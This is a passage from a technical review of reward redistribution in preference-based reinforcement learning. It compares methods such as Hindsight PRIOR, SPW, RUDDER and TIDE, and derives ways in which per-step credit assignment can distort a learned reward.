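The shuffled test covers only one model, and Hu and colleagues report the variation between runs only for DATC (0.16 over three runs). The gain was much smaller when they started from a Qwen3 model that already followed instructions well. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 72.8 to 73.7 percent, less than the variation between runs.

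*TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested random weights with the same variance as its own weights on mathematical reasoning, where the reward comes from checking the final answer. When an answer is better than average, TIDE gives more weight to tokens at which the model is uncertain and its predictions differ most from those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter model.

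| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 22 | 18 |
| TIDE with equal weights | 36 | 18 |
| TIDE with random weights | 36 | 18 |
| TIDE | 43 | 24 |

Random weights did no better than equal ones on either test, which again suggests that where credit is placed matters more than whether it is uneven. But on the 2024 problems, TIDE beat GRPO by 21 points, and still beat it by 14 with equal weights. Those 14 points must come from other changes, perhaps the removal of the KL penalty, so comparing TIDE with GRPO alone would have greatly overstated the value of placing credit well. Zhang and colleagues also used the 2024 problems to choose TIDE's settings, so the 2025 result is more reliable.

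*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) separates gains in a similar way. Its method, P2T, starts from a model that scores each step of a response and divides each step's score among its tokens. Rewarding only the outcome gave 48.0 percent accuracy. Giving every token the score of its step raised this to 50.6 percent, and dividing the score unevenly within steps raised it to 53.8 percent. Uneven division within steps accounted for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained. But when Hu and colleagues ran P2T with a reward model that scores whole responses, P2T scored 10.96, almost the same as equal weights.

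The noise test on RED is weaker evidence about placement, because Li and colleagues added noise to the shares instead of replacing them. The noisy shares would still correlate at about 0.7 with the originals, so the test doesn't show that random shares would work as well.

### Missing controls and replications

Neither Hindsight PRIOR nor ABC includes an ablation with shuffled attention weights. In Hindsight PRIOR, shuffling would show whether the world model's attention identifies useful steps or whether any uneven targets would help. In ABC, it would separate the effect of which tokens the reward model attends to from the effect of concentrating attention on a few tokens.

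Equal tuning is also rare. Chan and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every method on a task, which could favor some methods because the best learning rate for a single late reward may be wrong for 100 small ones. Verma and Metcalf took the competing methods' settings from the original papers, but chose the strength of their own extra loss separately for each benchmark. The experiments on Hindsight PRIOR, SPW and SCAR used five runs per task, which is few when success rates can vary by 15 points.

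Most of the repeat tests come from teams promoting a competing method, and their results often disagree with the original ones. Li and colleagues found that RED beat plain PPO, but Hu and colleagues found that it scored 6.14, far below the 10.87 scored with equal weights. RED may depend on PPO's critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Hindsight PRIOR has had even less independent testing, since Gao and colleagues reused its extra loss but not its attention weights.

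### Savings in labels, environment steps and computation

"Faster learning" can mean fewer preference labels, fewer steps in the environment or less computation. A method can save one of these while using more of another.

The Hindsight PRIOR results don't separate savings in labels from savings in environment steps, because new labels arrive on a fixed schedule during training. On Meta-World, Verma and Metcalf collected a batch of labels every 5,000 steps until they reached the maximum number. With the smallest budget, 400 labels in batches of 10, collection ends after about 200,000 steps. If two methods both finish learning after that point, the faster one uses fewer steps but the same number of labels. Measuring label savings separately would require training for the same number of steps with several label budgets. The world model needs no extra environment steps, but it adds computation,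 and Verma and Metcalf don't report training times.

SPW's label savings are easier to measure because it learns offline. With 100 labels, SPW succeeded more often on average than the plain sum did with 200. But someone also has to provide the demonstration, so the number of labels alone overstates the saving in human effort.

ABC, RED and SCAR can't reduce the number of labels needed, because they start from a reward model already trained on them, but they can reduce the number of responses the language model generates during training. This also saves computation if dividing the score takes little of it. ABC adds almost no computation to a training step, TIDE adds 3.6 percent to the training time, and DATC adds 5.7 to 9.1 percent to the GPU time. But SCAR's token version fell behind ABC for the same GPU time.

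## How redistribution can distort the recovered reward

A method can speed up learning without recovering the right reward. A policy can do well on a benchmark even when the reward model ranks individual steps wrongly, and the error may appear only when someone uses the same reward to train another policy or a different robot. How much harm a redistribution rule can do depends on what the preference labels alone determine about the reward.

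### What plain-sum labels can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many comparisons, assuming the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. If the comparisons cover every possible segment of every length, including zero, they determine the reward of every step that can occur. Repeated judgments of the same pair reveal the exact difference between the two returns, so comparing a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero, gives that step's reward.

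Skalse and colleagues leave segments of restricted length to future work, but a short derivation covers the usual case of equal lengths. If one segment covers steps 1 to 50 of an episode and another covers steps 2 to 51, they share 49 steps, so their returns differ by the reward at step 51 minus the reward at step 1. If enough overlapping pairs like this link all the states and actions, the labels determine every reward up to one added constant, which cancels in every comparison.

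That constant matters when episodes can end early, as PEBBLE's failure in Verma and Metcalf's 2022 grid test showed. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the plain-sum model also failed badly on their grid tasks, with both synthetic and human labels, until they fixed the constant.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete episodes determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping (and a constant in the return). Labels on complete text responses are comparisons of this kind, so they can't determine how to divide a score among the tokens. Robot segments can start and end anywhere in an episode, so their labels do constrain the division, and a redistribution rule chosen independently of the labels can contradict them.

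The result also depends on people making mistakes at the right rate. Suppose a risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe action always gives 0. The risky action is better on average, but the safe one would be better if the win were worth only 9. A judge who always picks the higher return ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so Knox and colleagues conclude that error-free labels can't identify the best action here. Most synthetic labels are error-free in this way. Comparing long, varied segments can still narrow down the relative sizes of the rewards, but how much it does so depends on the environment.

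### Why a fixed target helps with few labels and hurts with many

With enough varied labels and a correct preference model, the plain sum doesn't need an extra target. Adding one either leaves the result unchanged or introduces bias, an error that more labels don't remove. With few labels, however, the plain-sum estimate varies a lot depending on which segments people happened to compare, and a roughly correct target can reduce this variance by more than it adds in bias.

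As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose the labels alone estimate a step's reward with a variance of 100/n, where n is the number of labels, and the target is wrong by 1. A method that gives the label estimate and the target equal weight has a mean squared error of 25/n + 0.25.

| Labels | Error without the target | Error with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
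| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The target helps with fewer than 300 labels and hurts with more. These numbers are invented, so the crossover could come much earlier or later in practice.

In Hindsight PRIOR, Verma and Metcalf apply the extra loss to every labelled segment and average it together with the preference loss, so its relative strength is the same with 10,000 labels as with 100. Despite the method's name, this loss doesn't act like a Bayesian prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. The importance weights in SPW also stay the same, however many labels contradict them.

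*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a reward that a person wrote and learns a correction to it from preferences. One extra loss keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. Another applies to pairs that it ranks wrongly and favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. The method weakens both losses over successive rounds so that it can still learn the true reward if the assumptions behind them are false. Hindsight PRIOR could use the same safeguard by gradually reducing λ.

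The experiments don't show where the crossover lies. SPW's average lead over the plain sum grew from 17 points with 100 labels to 26 with 200, so there is no sign of a crossover in that range. But the plain sum did slightly worse with 200 labels than with 100, which suggests the results are very noisy, and the range is too narrow to show a bias that only matters with thousands of labels.

### When one step gets two different targets

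The two distortions that follow are derivations, not experimental results. The first can arise even if every predicted return is correct.

Suppose one segment consists of steps x and y and has a return of 4, and another consists of x and z and has a return of 2. A redistribution rule gives x a weight of 0.75 in the better segment and 0.1 in the worse one.

| Segment | Return | Weights | Targets | Return after fitting |
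|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 4 | 0.75, 0.25 | 3, 1 | 2.6 |
| x, z | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 1.8 | 3.4 |

A Markovian reward can give x only one value. If both segments appear equally often, the least-squares fit gives x the average of 3 and 0.2, which is 1.6. The other two steps match their targets, 1 for y and 1.8 for z, so the worse segment now has the higher return. Since both segments contain x, y's true reward must be 2 higher than z's, but its fitted reward is 0.8 lower.

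The preference loss counteracts this error but may be too weak to correct it. With the targets held fixed and λ = 5, the value Verma and Metcalf use on DeepMind Control, the label raises y only to 1.13 and lowers z only to 1.67. The model ranks the segments correctly only if λ is below 1.25 (with the extra losses of the two segments added together).

Recomputing the targets from the new returns, as Hindsight PRIOR does, can increase the distortion. Without the preference loss, a second round of fitting gives returns of 1.8 for the better segment and 4.2 for the worse one, and further rounds approach 0.7 and 5.3. At that limit, x has the same target in both segments and the extra loss is zero. Any positive rewards that match these weights exactly must give the worse segment 7.5 times the return of the better one. Only negative rewards can match the weights and also agree with the label, and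 they would be a poor solution in a task that can end early.

How often this happens depends on how much a step's weight varies between segments. Some variation is inevitable when the weights in each segment add up to 1, because a step then loses weight whenever a more prominent step is in the same segment. A reward that depends on the whole segment could match both targets, but the policy would then need that history too.

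### When the weights in the preference model are wrong

The second distortion arises when a method puts wrong weights inside the preference model. Suppose a grasp has a true reward of 2 and a placement has 1, and the judge simply adds up the rewards. The model assumes that the judge gives every grasp a weight of 0.8 and every placement a weight of 0.2. To reproduce the judge's choices, it must learn rewards of 2.5 and 5, because

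0.8 × 2.5 = 2 and 0.2 × 5 = 1.

The policy trains on the unweighted rewards, which make a placement worth twice as much as a grasp, when the opposite is true. The model still predicts every preference perfectly, even on new pairs, so its accuracy on held-out labels would not reveal the problem.

In general, the model learns the true reward divided by the weight. A step that the method weights heavily therefore ends up with too low a reward, which is the opposite of what the designers intended. Early in training the effect is reversed, because each label changes the estimate for grasping four times as much as the estimate for placing. Grasping can therefore have the higher estimated reward until the model has nearly fitted the labels. This may be one reason why uneven weights do well when labels are scarce.

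SPW limits the distortion by rescaling its weights within each segment. The steps in a segment of four grasps would get equal weights, as would those in a segment of four placements, so comparing the two would teach the model that grasping is better. The reversal is most likely when nearly every segment contains the same mixture of heavily and lightly weighted steps.

### When people weight steps and the model doesn't

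The opposite error occurs when people give some steps more weight but the model assumes a plain sum. Gao and colleagues motivate SPW with Daniel Kahneman's research, which suggests that people often judge an experience by a few decisive moments. If grasping and placing have true rewards of 2 and 1, and a judge weights them by 0.8 and 0.2, they contribute 1.6 and 0.2 to the judgment, and a plain-sum model learns those numbers as the rewards.

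| Weights the judge uses | Weights in the model | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 2 | 1 |
| Equal | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Equal | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

The plain sum still ranks grasping above placing, but it makes a grasp worth eight placements instead of two. A policy choosing between one grasp and three placements would wrongly choose the grasp.

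We can't tell from the labels alone which row applies, because they determine only the product of weight and reward. A person who pays little attention to placing would give the same labels as a person who doesn't care about it. Methods that learn the weights from the labels, such as Preference Transformer, face the same ambiguity. Resolving it would require other evidence about the weights, such as where people look or which moments they mention. Using the plain sum also assumes that people's uneven attention reflects what they value, which is wrong if they overlook steps they would care about on reflection.

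### Labels that reflect regret

People may also judge something other than the rewards within a clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much worse its actions were than the best ones available. Their measure builds on the optimal advantage of an action,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q* is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V* is the return from acting optimally from the start. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

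For example, an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both returns are −2, so the plain-sum model predicts that the two segments are equally likely to be preferred. The regret is 0 for the first segment and 4 for the second, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Using regret therefore addresses the objection by Assmus and colleagues that a sum of rewards may not distinguish approaching a goal from retreating.

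To test which model describes people better, the researchers had participants steer a delivery van around a grid. They first taught them the rewards as amounts of money, then collected 1,812 preferences from the 50 people who showed they understood the task. The regret model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on preferences it hadn't seen, compared with 0.62 for the plain sum and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choice the person made. The regret model is clearly better than the plain sum, but neither predicts individual choices well. The evidence comes from one simple game with rewards people had just learned, so it may not carry over to videos of robots.

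*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, a plain-sum model's per-step estimates approximate the optimal advantage rather than the reward. In the robot-arm example, approaching, grasping, carrying and placing would each get 0, because each is the best available action. A clumsy attempt that knocks the object out of reach would get −4, because it loses the whole return of 4.

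Training on the exact advantage keeps the same best policies, because an agent can earn at most 0 from any state and earns 0 by acting optimally. It also makes learning easier, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward. In tests on 100 small grid tasks, agents learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

Errors in the estimate do more harm when episodes can end early. An agent has an incentive to loop forever if it can return to a state after collecting a positive total reward, but to end the episode if every such loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues compared training on the estimated advantage to choosing the action with the highest estimate. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and this incentive correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Hindsight PRIOR's targets could worsen the problem,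 because a positive predicted return makes every target in the segment positive. Benchmarks with fixed-length episodes would hide the effect.

### Would further redistribution count credit twice?

RUDDER and regret-based labels lead to similar rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an optimal redistribution keeps the original problem's advantage function, so in both cases the agent can choose well without looking ahead. The main difference is that RUDDER's shares reflect how the current policy would continue, whereas regret is calculated as if behaviour were optimal from then on.

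If a reward model has already learned the optimal advantage, RUDDER's rule leaves its rewards unchanged as long as the predicted return assumes optimal actions from then on. The advantages still to come are then all 0, so the predicted return after each step is the sum of the advantages so far, and the change in the prediction is that step's own advantage. If the prediction assumes a weaker policy, the shares differ from the original rewards, but their total stays the same, so no credit counts twice.

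A method counts credit twice if it adds a second round of shaping instead of replacing the reward. Suppose the potential is V*. A correct grasp lowers V* from 4 to 1, because the arm has collected the reward of 3, so the shaping adds −3. The advantage of the grasp was 0, so its new reward is −3, while a failed grasp that loses the object gets −4 − 4 = −8. The best policy stays the same, but the agent must again learn long-term values to see that the grasp is worthwhile, so it loses the benefit of the labels.

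Attention-based targets carry a different risk, because they can penalize correct actions. Suppose the arm approaches correctly in the first of four steps and then knocks the object out of reach in the second, for a total advantage of −4. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the targets are −0.4, −2, −0.4 and −1.2. The whole −4 came from the second step, but the targets spread half of it over the other three, which were as good as possible in the circumstances. The approach therefore gets a target of −0.4 although it was the right action.

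Wrong weights in the preference model, by contrast, do less damage if labels reflect regret. The model then learns the advantage divided by a positive weight, so the best action in each state still gets 0 and all others remain negative. By the theorem of Knox and colleagues, the best policies don't change. This holds only if the best action gets 0. If the model has learned an unwanted constant, dividing by uneven weights turns it into a different bonus for each step.

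### What the published measurements show

Verma and Metcalf report that Hindsight PRIOR recovers 20 percent more reward on Meta-World and 15 percent more on DeepMind Control. These figures match its lead over the average of the four competing methods in normalised success rate or return. They measure how well the policy performed while it trained alongside the reward model, not how close the learned reward was to the true one.

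A policy's performance doesn't always reflect the accuracy of the reward it was trained on. Shaping can change every reward without harming the policy, and a policy can fail to learn from an accurate reward. On some tasks, performance may be almost useless for judging the reward. Gao and colleagues chose Meta-World over D4RL, a popular collection of offline tasks, because earlier work had shown that agents can reach high returns on D4RL even with incorrect rewards.

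Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence to compare histograms of the true and learned rewards on the peg-pulling task. The divergence was 0.48 for SPW and 4.46 for the plain sum. Like the true reward, SPW's learned reward was low for most steps and high for a few, although it was high for somewhat more steps than the true reward was.

But a histogram ignores which step got which reward. If the true rewards are 0, 3, 0 and 1 and a model predicts 3, 0, 1 and 0, the histograms are identical and the divergence is 0. Yet the correlation between the two is −0.67, and the model gives its highest reward to approaching and 0 to grasping. The histograms show that SPW avoids the plain model's flat rewards, but they don't show whether it gives the high rewards to the right steps.

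Gao and colleagues plotted rewards step by step within segments of the box-closing and dial-turning tasks. SPW's rewards followed the true rewards closely. Preference Transformer's rewards varied more than those from the plain sum on box-closing but still differed greatly from the true ones. These plots cover only a few segments, so an average over many randomly chosen segments would be stronger evidence.

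### Tests that would detect a distorted reward

One option is to measure how closely the learned rewards match the true rewards on the same steps, using behaviour not used in training. The 2025 PRIMT study did this with R² on five robot-arm tasks and found large errors in some versions of the method. Verma and Metcalf's 2022 grid experiment also measured a distance between the learned and true rewards. Per-step agreement would reveal the shuffled rewards above, but it also penalises harmless changes. For example, the optimal advantage is 0 at every step of the successful robot-arm segment, so it appears unrelated to the true rewards even though it leads to the same best policy.

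EPIC, a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), avoids this problem. It first converts each reward function into a standard form,

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions from a fixed distribution. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping. EPIC then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms. The result is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping, scale or an added constant, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

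*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that calculating EPIC distance exactly requires every possible transition. This is feasible only in small environments, so larger ones require estimates from samples. EPIC also compares rewards for single transitions, so it can't directly assess shares that depend on the rest of the segment. It ignores added constants, giving +1 and −1 per step the same standard form, even though these constants matter in a task with early endings. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is sound, which means a policy trained on the learned reward can lose a large part of the return it could have achieved even when the distance is small.

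A more practical test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy from scratch and measure its true return. Hindsight PRIOR's experiments trained the policy and reward model together, and new labels kept correcting the reward in the places the policy visited. A new policy may explore elsewhere and find uncorrected errors. *VaDar* (2026) lists this problem among the limits of per-step rewards learned from preferences, along with the large datasets they can require. SPW fixes its reward before training the policy, but its agents learn offline, so they have less opportunity to exploit a mistake.

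Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build a similar check into training. In each round, they optimise a policy for the current reward and ask for comparisons of its behaviour with a reference policy's. If the policy has found a way to exploit the reward, they will see this in the labels. They applied this procedure to human-written rewards, but researchers could also use it to look for errors introduced by redistribution.

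The most demanding test of a recovered reward is to train on it in a changed environment. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in three steps through the left door or five through the right, and receives a reward of −1 per step. The optimal advantage is 0 for going left and −2 for going right. If someone then blocks the left door, a robot trained on the true reward will learn to go right, but one trained on the old advantage can stay at the blocked door forever, because trying to walk through it still gives a reward of 0 and going right still gives −2. RUDDER's shares, and any others based on expected future returns, have the same weakness.

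Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that data revealing only Q-values, or quantities computed from them, can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so the problem may be less severe for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Knox and colleagues took rewards learned from human preferences and tested them on other grids with the same true reward. Similar tests on redistributed rewards would show whether a method had learned what people value or only which actions worked in the original environment.
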